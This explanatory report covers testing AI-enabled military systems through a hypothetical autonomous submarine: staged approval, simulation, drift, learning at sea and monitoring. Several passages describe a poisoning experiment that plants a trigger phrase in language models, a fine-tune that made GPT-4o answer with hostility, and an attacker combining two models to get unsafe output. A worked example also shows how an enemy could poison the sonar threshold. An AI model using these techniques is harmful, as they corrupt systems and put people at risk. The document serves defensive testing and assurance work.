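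According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can change a model's output, and a model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no simple meaning. Testers therefore find it hard to generalise from the cases they tried to untested ones.

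### Testing the whole system

Testers must test the model inside the complete system, examining how it interacts with the other components and the consequences of its errors. They must also consider what happens when engineers compress or convert the model to run on different equipment. For example, the submarine's computer may be much smaller than the one ashore, so engineers might round the model's parameters to save memory. The model could then label some borderline sounds "warship" that it previously labeled "civilian", even though nobody has retrained it.

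Components that work well separately can fail when combined. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates this with an undersea vehicle that senses its surroundings, interprets what it detects, decides what to do and acts. A delay or a badly calibrated sensor at the start can cause larger problems in every later stage. Testers who give each component perfect inputs will therefore overestimate how well the vehicle performs.

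Separate security and safety teams can also miss a problem that involves both fields. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a security team that checks for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both may approve the robot without checking whether a doctored sensor input could make it move dangerously.

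A whole system can behave very differently from its parts tested alone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two language models that each complied with less than 3 per cent of malicious requests when attacked alone. An attacker who used the two in combination got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. The study did not involve vehicles, so its figures do not apply to them, but the result supports the manual's decision to require whole-system tests.

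### Testing with the users

Testers must then find out whether a system's users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. They also assess how much work the system can handle, the quality of the instructions users receive, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

The last of these makes little sense for a submarine that is out of contact, since nobody will be watching when it does something unexpected. Its users act mainly before departure and after each contact, so user tests for a long patrol should focus on those moments. Testers could give officers a set of orders, ask them what the submarine will do if a fishing fleet enters the marked area, then run the scenario to check their answers. They could also insert a fault in the records from a mock patrol and see whether the operators notice it during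 a short contact. An officer who cannot predict the submarine's behaviour in these exercises is not in a good position to approve five days without supervision.

### Simulation and the number of possible conditions

Live trials can cover only a tiny part of what a submarine might meet. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces could easily number in the billions or trillions. Fifteen factors with five settings each, for example, give 5^15, or about 30.5 billion combinations. Simulating them all at a million missions a day would take about 84 years.

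Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual names, makes the problem manageable by covering interactions between a few factors at a time. The fifteen factors form 105 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, so there are 2,625 combinations to cover. One mission tests 105 of them, one for each pair, so covering them all takes at least 25 missions. With fifteen factors the real number is higher because some combinations inevitably repeat, but a few dozen missions are enough. A suite designed around pairs might still miss a fault that needs three conditions together, such as ice, a low battery and a nearby net.

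The order and timing of events also matter on a long patrol. One-hour simulations could cover every pair of conditions and still miss a fault that appears only when a storm hits on day 3 and the sonar then fails on day 9.

The Department of Defense manual calls for testers to combine live trials with simulation, partly so that they can explore failures safely. They can flood a simulated hull a thousand times without losing a vehicle. Before anyone relies on a simulator as evidence, it must go through verification, validation and accreditation (official acceptance for a particular use). How faithfully it represents the system and its environment matters most, and testers can check this by running the same missions in the simulator and at sea. If the real submarine drifts twice as far as the simulated one, they should correct the simulator before using it to predict a two-week patrol. A simulator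 that passes these checks will still omit any hazards its builders didn't think of.

### Tests against an adversary

Live fire tests of AI systems must include attacks on the AI itself. The manual lists four of them:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train or test a model;
- evasion, in which an attacker deceives a finished model, for instance by fitting a warship with machinery that sounds like a trawler's;
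- interrogation, in which an attacker queries a system to obtain information from it;
- extraction, the retrieval of specific information or features from data.

A long unsupervised period makes it easier for an enemy to probe a system and learn how it responds. An enemy who suspects that a submarine is nearby could play different sounds into the water and note which ones make it turn away. An operator with a live link might notice the pattern after a few attempts, but a submarine out of contact could respond to the same trick for days. Testers should therefore let the team playing the enemy keep trying for the full length of a planned mission, because a single attempt per trial would reveal much less.

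### Types of AI that the manual leaves out

The Department of Defense manual's current procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures mature.

The exclusion follows from how the tests work. Testers can count mistakes on a labelled recording because it has a correct answer. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems explains that reinforcement learning suits tasks in which a model makes a series of choices in a changing environment, with no known correct answer for each input. If the submarine turns left to avoid a ferry and meets a fishing net an hour later, testers cannot simply mark the turn right or wrong. The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later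 editions.

Systems that the manual does not cover are not necessarily banned. A navy could train a submarine's steering by reinforcement learning in a simulator, freeze the result and send it to sea. If the submarine were armed, the directive on autonomous weapons would still require realistic testing. But the testers would have to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough, and would have no agreed standard to cite if a programme manager pressed them to finish early.

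The Pentagon is fielding AI systems before the procedures for testing them are ready. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Although Agent Network is not a vehicle, the promised testing has to rely on methods that the 2024 manual described as not yet mature.

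### Models that change during the tests

Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train each model, including whether they train it during the tests. They must also identify the checks needed after training, keep track of data and model versions, and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

Retraining a system during testing can greatly change what its test record supports. Suppose the submarine completes 1,000 vehicle-days without a critical failure, which would support about 17 days alone by the usual failure-rate calculation. If engineers retrained its steering model after every 200 days, the newest version would have been tested for only 200 days. That supports 3.4 days alone, a difference that reporting just the total would hide. The evidence about leaks and batteries would still cover all 1,000 days, because retraining the software doesn't change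 the hardware.

If a model keeps training during the trials, each day's results come from a slightly different model. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems calls results for such systems "only a snapshot" of their performance.

### Plans for after departure

Testing continues after a system enters service. Under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests and reports after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment. Test organisations must support ways to detect drift promptly, to alert people or disengage the system automatically, and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance declines.

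An automatic alert is of little use while the submarine is out of contact. If its sonar starts to pick up unfamiliar engine sounds an hour after a contact, its operators may not find out for five days. Planners of long patrols therefore have to decide which problems can wait for the next contact and which the submarine must handle by itself. Testers then need to trigger each of the submarine's own responses, such as switching to a safer mode, to check that it is safe.

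Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". Their definition also requires that any declaration of assurance depend on continuing work to maintain it, including retesting at intervals or after certain events. On this view, an approval for five days in summer coastal water would not cover five days under winter ice, and it would lapse if the navy stopped checking for drift.

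### Assumptions that agentic systems break

Richard and colleagues examine a harder case: software agents that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources, and keep memories between tasks. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions that hold less well for agents. The last column of the table applies these assumptions to a hypothetical submarine that carries such an agent.

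| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How a long patrol could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent invents a plan that fits none of the classes |
| Known inputs | They can specify in advance what the system will receive | The agent chooses which sensors and records to consult |
| Fixed connections | They know every platform and tool the system will use | It joins a relay buoy that the navy added after the tests |
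| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small choice on day 1 changes everything that follows |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories alter its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | The parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Two agents each make sound plans that conflict |
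| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Nobody is in contact |

A submarine out of contact violates the last assumption no matter what software it runs. Whether the other assumptions hold depends much more on the system's design. A frozen model that only labels sounds has no memory or goals of its own, and Richard and colleagues exclude such classical systems from their analysis. They also study command posts rather than vehicles, and they infer the problems from documents and about a dozen interviews without testing any agents. The table is better read as a list of things to check than as proof that agents cannot be tested.

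They conclude that testers can still support narrower claims. A navy might show that an agent performs one task acceptably in a defined area, with hard limits on its actions, even though it could not show that the agent will behave well on every patrol. They also suggest setting conditions under which evidence expires, and keeping a frozen copy of the approved system. Operators would replay a sample of real mission inputs through the copy and compare its behaviour with that of the system in service. For the submarine, this would mostly have to happen in port, because sonar recordings are too large to send by acoustic link. The comparison could reveal that the submarine's memories had changed its behaviour, but only after the patrol had ended.

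### Whether testers have the means

This testing requires people, test ranges and software that the Pentagon may not have. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes much of the test infrastructure as outdated and says that realistic simulation tools are missing or at an early stage. The few tools that exist mostly serve one programme each. Experienced testers often know little about autonomy, and many AI specialists are unfamiliar with military testing.

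*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon supply testers and contractors with shared, validated simulation tools so that they don't each build their own. For submersibles, a shared and well-checked model of the ocean would be especially valuable, because months of sea trials are expensive. But a mistake in a shared model could mislead every programme that used it. The study also recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because otherwise there may be "hidden AI" that testers do not know to test.

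### Keeping the tests themselves safe

Testers often have to run an autonomous system before they understand all its dangers, since finding them is one purpose of the test. The guidebook on autonomous systems warns against discovering safety problems through accidents and fixing them one by one. It also warns that safety monitors are harder to get right if engineers add them late. A submarine trial would need at least dummy torpedoes, an area clear of other ships, and an independent way to stop the vehicle.

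CNAS argues that test safety rules should reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems. Rules written for crewed aircraft and ships protect the people on board. An uncrewed submarine carries nobody, so a navy could reasonably run its battery dangerously low to see what happens, and accept that it may lose the vehicle. The navy would still need to protect divers, ferry passengers and the crew of the support ship.

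Cautious testing can also leave gaps in the evidence. If the support crew takes over whenever the submarine comes within 500 metres of another vessel, testers never learn whether the submarine would have avoided a collision. They can reduce the problem by using uncrewed target boats and letting the submarine get closer before intervening. When they intervene to prevent harm, they should count the event as a failure, because nobody will be there to intervene on the real patrol.

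### A staged programme from hours to weeks

A navy can combine these pieces by extending the submarine's time alone in stages. Richard and colleagues list staged fielding as one way to gather evidence in service. The programme below is an invented example, and none of the documents prescribes its numbers.

The navy first works ashore, where it tests the sonar model on withheld recordings, runs the complete software in simulation and freezes the version it will take to sea. By the end of each stage, it then needs enough vehicle-days without a critical failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a vehicle has at least a 95 per cent chance of reaching the next time limit without one. If the failure rate is constant, that takes about 58.4 failure-free vehicle-days for each day a vehicle will operate alone. The totals in the table are cumulative.

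| Time alone to be approved | Clean vehicle-days needed | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 15 | It avoids target boats, and it surfaces correctly when its time runs out |
| 2 days | 117 | It copes with currents, traffic and missing satellite fixes |
| 5 days | 292 | Officers can predict its behaviour, and a mock enemy fails to deceive it for a full 5 days |
| 14 days | 818 | It handles winter weather and equipment faults that testers introduce late in the run |

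Before each approval, the submarine must also complete ten runs of the full proposed length, with a support ship nearby, to catch faults that appear only after a certain time. This check is fairly coarse. Ten clean runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only faults that would spoil more than about 26 per cent of runs. For stronger evidence that does not assume a constant failure rate, the navy would need 59 clean runs. At 5 days each, these would take 295 vehicle-days, almost the same as the total in the table, but the shorter runs from earlier stages would not count towards the 59.

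Once the navy has approved unsupervised runs of up to 5 days, the submarine can collect further evidence during them. The testers must be able to reconstruct each run from the submarine's records. If those records are missing or damaged, the testers cannot call the run clean just because the submarine returned.

Four submarines would each need about 205 days at sea without a critical failure to reach the 14-day stage. One such failure just before the end would cut the limit the evidence supports from 14 days to about 9. The navy should then keep the limit at 5 days, the last stage it approved, while engineers find the cause. If they change the steering software to fix the fault, some of the earlier evidence may no longer count.

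Approval to attack needs different evidence, because the number of days at sea is a poor measure of how well the submarine recognises ships. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it mislabels fewer than one civilian ship in 1,000, testers need it to classify about 3,000 civilian ships without a mistake. That would take 90 hours in a strait where 200 pass every 6 hours, but almost ten years in an ocean area where only 5 pass every 6 days. The navy would therefore collect most of the evidence in busy waters, but it could not count repeated passes by the same ferry as separate ships, and it would have to show that the ships there resemble those on the planned patrol. Until the navy had done so, the submarine could go out for 14 days, but only unarmed.

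Testing would need about 3,500 clean vehicle-days to support a full 60 days without contact, or 2.4 years at sea for each of the four submarines. The original patrol, with contact every 5 days, needs only the third stage's 292 clean vehicle-days, so surfacing for contact shortens testing by years, though it also puts the submarine at risk of discovery.

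## Why is learning after deployment treated as a risk?

Test results describe one particular model, and learning replaces it with an untested one. The new model may be better, but a submarine that updates its own sonar software at sea may choose its targets with a version that was not tested before it left port. A serious argument for allowing learning is that a frozen model gets worse as its surroundings change, and a submarine out of contact cannot receive a corrected one.

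### What an update does to the evidence

The frozen sonar model classified 3,000 civilian ships without a mistake, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that it mislabels at most about 0.1 per cent of such ships.

If the model learns at sea and then labels 2 per cent of civilian ships differently, its error rate could rise to at most 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 per cent, because the updated model can be wrong about a ship only if the old model was wrong or the label has changed. In the busy strait, the expected number of mislabelled ships in 6 hours could rise from 0.2 to as high as 4.2.

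Most of the changed labels must be errors. The old model was right about at least 99.9 per cent of these ships, and because the only labels are "warship" and "civilian", changing a correct label always makes it wrong. Corrections can account for at most 0.1 of the 2 percentage points, so the new model mislabels at least 1.9 per cent of the ships. Further learning can barely improve a model in conditions where its record is already nearly perfect. It can improve the model a lot only where the model performs badly, which is usually outside the tested conditions.

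Engineers also have to measure the 2 per cent. They can do this without knowing the right answers, by playing the same recordings to both versions and counting the labels that differ. If 60 out of 3,000 differ, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be as high as 2.5 per cent. The bound on errors is then about 2.6 per cent. Confidence in that bound is also lower, because two statements that each have 95 per cent confidence are only guaranteed 90 per cent confidence together.

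Changes from repeated updates add up. If each day's learning changes 0.5 per cent of the labels, five days could change 2.5 per cent and a 60-day patrol 30 per cent. Some labels would probably change back, but nobody ashore would know how many. Testing each version would restore the original bound, but the model would have to identify another 3,000 ships correctly, which would take 90 hours in the strait. A model that updates daily would change before the test ended.

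With conventional software, engineers could also inspect the change itself. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains why this is difficult with a neural network. Designers normally trace each detailed requirement back to a broader one, but they cannot do this for thousands of weights (the network's parameters) set by training. The safety case therefore depends more on tests of one exact set of weights.

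### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on new examples can erase what a model learned from old ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums that involved adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 that involved adding two. It learned the new sums easily, but a single round of the new training disrupted its answers to the old ones. The network was tiny, and engineers have since found ways to reduce the effect. One is to mix old examples with new ones, but a submarine would have to carry the old recordings to do this.

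Even the one-threshold sonar model can forget. In the noisy strait, its background average rose from 40 to 48 decibels and its threshold from 50 to 54. When the submarine returns to quiet water, the threshold falls slowly. If each background sound moves the average 1 per cent of the way towards its own level, the software needs 69 sounds before it will again report a ship at 52 decibels, as it would have done on the day it left port.

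### Learning from unrepresentative examples

Engineers ashore can choose a balanced set of training recordings, but a submarine learning at sea can only record what it happens to pass. In an empty stretch of ocean, almost all of its new examples would be background noise.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that repeatedly tuning a system for one place can harm its performance elsewhere. Its example is a weapon that developers train on many kinds of terrain but check only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropical settings it was originally trained for, and nobody will notice until it is sent to one. The paper supports this warning with argument rather than an experiment, and it discusses tuning by developers. A machine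 that tunes itself on patrol would have the same problem with even fewer checks.

Sometimes the damage appears in an unrelated task. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of selected questions that had nothing to do with code, such as questions about its wishes. The original model gave no such answers. The figure doesn't apply to sonar software, which is much simpler and doesn't express opinions. But the experiment shows that testing only the skill an update was meant to change can miss the update's most important effect.

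### Learning from its own mistakes

At sea, nobody tells an autonomous submarine which sounds came from ships. If it learns from the labels its software assigns, it can train on its own mistakes and make more of them.

For example, the submarine might hear the same ten sounds every day. Five are background noise at 40 decibels, and five are ships at 48, 51, 54, 71 and 76 decibels, which average 60. Each night the software recalculates the average loudness of the sounds it has labelled "background" and of those it has labelled "ship", and sets the next day's threshold halfway between the two averages. On day 1 it misses only the quietest ship. Counting that ship as background raises the background average, and leaving it out of the ship average raises that too, so the threshold goes up.

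| Day | Threshold in decibels | Ships missed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 52.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 58.8 | 3 |

Nothing in the water changed. The threshold would have stayed at 50 if the labels had been correct or if it had been frozen. It stops rising after day 4 only because the two remaining ships are so loud. In the submarine's own records, the result would even look like an improvement, because every sound is now further from the threshold than the nearest one was on day 1.

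Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small model on encyclopedia text, had it write new text, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. After nine rounds, the model produced a list of coloured jackrabbits when given a passage about medieval architecture. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original text in each round, the quality fell much less. A learning submarine could also keep some of its original labelled recordings, but these would not include new types of ship.

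The system's actions also affect which examples it learns from. If the steering software learns from one false alarm that a channel is dangerous, the submarine will avoid the channel and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a more dangerous hypothetical case, in which a weapon learns to favour supply targets and gradually moves on to civilian bridges and power plants. This could happen only if the designers allowed the weapon to revise what counts as a target. A system that learns only how its rudder responds could not change its targets in this way.

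### Deliberate poisoning

An enemy who knows that a submarine learns from what it hears can play sounds to mislead it. To hide a ship at 52 decibels from the one-threshold model, he has to raise its background average from 40 to just over 44. He can do this by playing sounds at 49 decibels, just quiet enough for the software to label them as background. If each sound again moves the average by 1 per cent of the difference, and the submarine hears no other background sounds, he needs 59 sounds, which takes about an hour at one a minute.

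An enemy could play the same sounds to a frozen model all day, and it would still report the ship. The enemy could repeatedly exploit a weakness the model already has, but could not create a new one by playing sounds to the submarine.

An attacker can need surprisingly few poisoned examples to corrupt a model. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If that pattern held for sonar models, collecting more clean data would be a poor defence. However, the researchers poisoned the models during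 their original training and planted a simple behaviour, so the figure does not show how many sounds it would take to mislead a warship detector.

### Vehicles growing apart

Ten submarines can pool their clean vehicle-days only while they run identical software. A pooled record of 1,000 days supports about 17 days of unsupervised operation. Once each submarine has learned its own version of the steering software, that record splits into ten records of 100 days, each supporting only about 1.7 days.

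Two vehicles can differ more from each other than either does from the original model. If every submarine's sonar model classifies up to 2 per cent of sounds differently from the original, two submarines may classify up to 4 per cent differently from each other. One could label a sound as a warship while the other labels the same sound as a trawler.

Ordinary tests may not reveal how much the versions have diverged. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described 50 copies of an image model trained on the same pictures, with only the random numbers used in training changed. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test pictures, but their scores varied much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated photographs. Starting from the same model should make submarines that learn in different seas more alike than these copies, though the differences in their data should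 have the opposite effect.

Some variety among the submarines' models is useful, because identical submarines can all fall for the same trick, while ten different models might not. The navy could keep the versions the same by sharing updates, but then one poisoned submarine could mislead the whole fleet. Sharing is also slow under water. A model with a million 16-bit parameters would take 53 minutes to send at the Rhode Island rate of about 5,000 bits a second.

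### The case for learning at sea

The test evidence for a frozen model also goes out of date. If 2 per cent of the sounds on a patrol are of a kind the tests did not include, the model could be wrong about all of them, and the bound on its error rate rises to about 2.1 per cent, as it does after an update.

Colijn and Podar note that surroundings change more the longer a war lasts, and that software that recognises soldiers by their uniforms can fail when the uniforms change. They also worry that systems that adapt by themselves may change more than operators can monitor. These points support both sides of the argument over learning in the field, though Colijn and Podar use them to argue that testing cannot make such weapons controllable at all. That goes too far for simple systems, such as a one-threshold model whose limited range testers can check in full.

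Adaptation can reduce the overall error rate in the noisy strait. Assume that background sounds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3 decibels, and ship sounds with one of 4. In quiet water, a threshold of 50 produces a false alarm for only 0.04 per cent of background sounds. In the strait, where the average is 48, it produces one for 25 per cent. The learned threshold of 54 cuts this to 2.3 per cent, but it misses 6.7 per cent of ships instead of 0.6. If the two kinds of sound are equally common, the overall error rate falls from about 13 per cent to 4.5. The value of this change depends on what the submarine does with its labels. It is an improvement for a survey vessel that photographs every contact, but it may well not be for a submarine that has to avoid hitting ferries.

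Sending corrections from shore takes time. If a new type of engine appears on day 21 of the patrol, the submarine cannot send a recording to its operators until day 25. Engineers would then have five days to label it, retrain the model and test the result before the next contact on day 30. The submarine would have used the old model for nine days after the engine appeared, and longer if it missed a contact. On a patrol with no contact with shore, it could not receive any corrections.

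Learning works best when the vehicle can measure its own mistakes. In 2022 Michael O'Connell and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology published Neural-Fly, a flight-control system for small drones. They trained its neural network on 12 minutes of flight data, in winds of up to 6.1 metres a second, and then froze the network. In flight, the software used the difference between the drone's expected and measured motion to adjust only a small set of numbers used to combine the network's outputs. The drone could follow its course accurately in winds of up to 12.1 metres a second, about twice the highest wind speed in its training data.

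A submersible's steering software could adapt as growth builds up on the hull. If the propeller turns at its usual rate but the Doppler log shows a lower speed, the software has a reliable measurement to learn from. Sonar recognition software has no such check, so if an enemy fits quieter engines and the software labels the ships as background, nothing on board reveals the error. Learning from those labels would make the error worse. The argument for adaptation is therefore fairly strong for steering but weak for choosing targets, unless a person confirms the labels.

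### What evidence would favour each side

A navy could compare a frozen model with a learning one by replaying recordings from past patrols through both, in their original order. People ashore would first establish what each sound was. Overall accuracy would not be enough, because a learning model could do well on average and still fail badly for a day after moving to a different sea. The replays should include returns to earlier conditions, long stretches without ships, and an enemy who plays misleading sounds.

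Slow drift would favour freezing the model. If the frozen model's error rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent during a patrol, a learning system that changes 2 per cent of labels is a poor way to prevent that rise, and engineers can retrain the model in port. The case for learning would be stronger if the frozen model's error rate regularly reached 5 per cent within days while the learning model's stayed below 1 per cent. If the learning model's error rate stayed below 1 per cent in all 59 independent replayed patrols, the navy could be 95 per cent confident that it would exceed that limit on fewer than about 5 per cent of similar patrols.

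Such a test would examine the learning process instead of one finished model, so an update would not automatically invalidate it. However, it would apply only to seas and enemies like those in the recordings. It would also work better for sonar than for steering, because steering differently would have changed the sounds the submarine heard.

### How aviation regulators separate learned from learning systems

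Civil aviation regulators also have to decide whether to approve software that keeps changing. The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which changes during operation. The agency avoids the common terms "offline" and "online" because people might think they refer to an internet connection.

For learned AI, the designer must provide evidence of safety before the software enters service. An airline's aircraft may record data in flight, and the designer may use it to train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. This limits how often the software can be updated, so the FAA wants methods that match the amount of checking to the change. It also expects designers to consider the full range of conditions over a product's life, with in-service monitoring for later changes in those conditions.

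The roadmap accepts that nobody can approve every version of a learning AI separately. The evidence therefore has to cover the learning itself, through checks built into the learning process or checks during operation. The FAA regards this as a research topic for now. It warns that such a system may learn something inaccurate, or something that doesn't apply elsewhere, and become less safe than it originally was. Possible remedies include active monitoring and recurrent certification, which would require the system to be reapproved from time to time. A submarine could be recertified in port, but hardly during a silent patrol.

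Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, makes the same distinction in its guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at approval. It excludes online learning, as well as systems that make and carry out decisions without human supervision. If the invented submarine were an aircraft that learned on patrol, it would be excluded on both counts. EASA also said it would not at first accept even frozen models trained on labelled examples in functions that need the two highest levels of assurance.

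In June 2026 EASA released for comment a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The new scope includes operations in which the human user may be "not present during the operation", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Guidance on reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in service, because developers can freeze such a model before the first flight. In EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the agency still says that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating context, among other things. It advises regulators to ask how an operator will detect drift after deployment.

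The agency proposed a separate set of detailed rules in November 2025, but they have not yet taken effect. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

Industry standards start from frozen models too. A joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting a process for certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. The first version will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples, according to The Air Current. The committee's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation from August 2025, gives June 2026 as the target for publication.

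These limits are not permanent. The regulators have started with the systems they know how to collect evidence for, and the FAA suggests gaining experience on small uncrewed aircraft, where a failure usually does less harm. That reasoning supports early trials of learning on an unarmed survey submersible near a support ship, but not on an armed one out of contact.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its test manual do not ban in-field learning outright either, though they require testing when a system changes. If a drone returns to base every evening, engineers could in principle test each day's update overnight. But a submarine that updates its sonar model on day 22 of a patrol has no testers on board, and its next contact is three days away.

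## How is behaviour kept within tested bounds during a mission?

Engineers can keep a system close to the version they tested by limiting how much of it can change on board and adding a separate monitor that can take over. The most cautious option is to change nothing until the system returns. A navy that wants more adaptation can retrain the model ashore, let a copy learn without giving it control, let a few settings change within tested limits, or allow learning at sea under a monitor.

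### Freezing the model and checking it at start-up

Freezing a model helps only if the submarine loads the version that engineers approved. A digital signature lets the submarine's computer check this. Ashore, a program reduces the approved file to a short string called a hash, and an official signs the hash with a secret key. At start-up, the computer hashes the file it is about to load and checks the result against the signature. If even one parameter has changed, the hash will differ and the check will fail. The computer can then load a signed spare or keep the torpedoes disarmed.

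The start-up check catches damaged files, outdated versions and files that an enemy has altered but cannot sign. It misses mistakes already in the approved file and memory faults that corrupt the model after start-up. Repeating the check during the patrol helps catch these faults, provided the computer checks the copy in use and not just the file on disk. The signature also has to cover the settings. If the sonar software reads its threshold from an unsigned file, somebody could change how it labels ships without touching the model.

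Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that engineers can treat a model that is not learning as deterministic. But a frozen model can pass every signature check and still repeat the same mistake throughout a patrol. For example, Navy SBIR's call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, reports that existing target-recognition software performs worse in coastal water because it cannot tell targets from clutter. The software was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life.

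### Stored information can change a frozen system

A system's behaviour can change while its parameters stay fixed, because its output also depends on stored data. For example, engineers could sign the sonar formula that sets the threshold halfway between two running averages, but keep the averages in a separate, unsigned data file. The signature would stay valid even if new averages moved the threshold from 50 to 54 decibels.

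Maps can cause similar trouble. Suppose the steering software marks a one-kilometre square as blocked whenever the sonar reports an obstacle, and never clears the mark. If the submarine's route home passes through a strait ten squares wide, one false alarm in each square of a row across the strait would close the route. Trials that each begin with an empty map would be unlikely to reveal this. Agents that keep written notes between tasks, like those Richard and colleagues studied, have the same problem in a form that is harder to inspect.

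Engineers can make stored records expire, cap their number, or restore the approved starting memory at each contact. On the invented patrol, with a reset every 5 days, testers would have to study 5 days of accumulated records instead of 60. But a reset also deletes records of real obstacles, so the submarine might run into a net it had already found. To avoid relying entirely on resets, testers can start some trials with the memory from the end of a long patrol.

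### Recording at sea and retraining ashore

Retraining ashore lets a model improve between missions without changing during one. The submarine can store recordings for retraining on an ordinary drive, because an underwater microphone that takes 48,000 two-byte samples a second produces about 8.3 gigabytes a day, or 500 over 60 days. But sending one day's recording over the Rhode Island acoustic link would take about 154 days, so most of the data has to wait until the submarine reaches port.

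*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes storing data for later labelling and retraining as a common industry strategy, but notes that this does not guarantee the system's immediate safety. It also recommends keeping data that a monitor has flagged as unsafe, which is useful for building later tests. A submarine should keep a random sample of its data too, because the flagged data would not include errors that the monitor missed.

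The US Navy already retrains models for underwater drones this way. Its Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) began with mine detection. ExecutiveBiz reports that five companies' tools for managing such models moved from prototype to production. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that one of the five, Domino Data Lab, won a $16.5 million deal to continue the work. A year later it received a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that teaching the drones to recognise new mines used to take up to six months, and that Domino says it now takes days. A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment.

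Retraining can be faster still with a radio link, though a submarine would have to surface to use one. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, describes a July exercise near Hawaii in which helicopters dropped floating microphones to listen for submarines. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says operators on the ground retrained the sonar models on new sounds "in minutes" and sent the results back to the helicopter over an encrypted link.

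Testers also have to check the new model. This can be quick if they have enough recordings, since replaying 3,000 one-minute recordings at 100 times normal speed takes half an hour. But they may not have that many recordings of a new type of engine. If they have 30 and the model labels them all correctly, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it mislabels fewer than about 10 per cent of such sounds.

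### A learning copy with no control

A navy can also let a copy of the model learn at sea while the submarine's software continues to act on the frozen original's labels. The software only records the copy's labels, so a bad or poisoned update to the copy cannot make the submarine turn or fire. Engineers often call this arrangement shadow mode.

The copy also lets engineers compare the two versions by checking only the cases where they disagree. In the busy strait, about 4,000 civilian vessels pass in five days. If the versions disagree about 2 per cent of them, people ashore need to examine only 80 recordings to find out which version made fewer mistakes, because the versions are both right or both wrong about all the others. With two possible labels, exactly one version is right in each disagreement. If the frozen model was right about 70 of the 80 and the copy about the other 10, the copy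 made 60 more mistakes, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points higher. The 80 recordings would not reveal vessels that both versions mislabelled.

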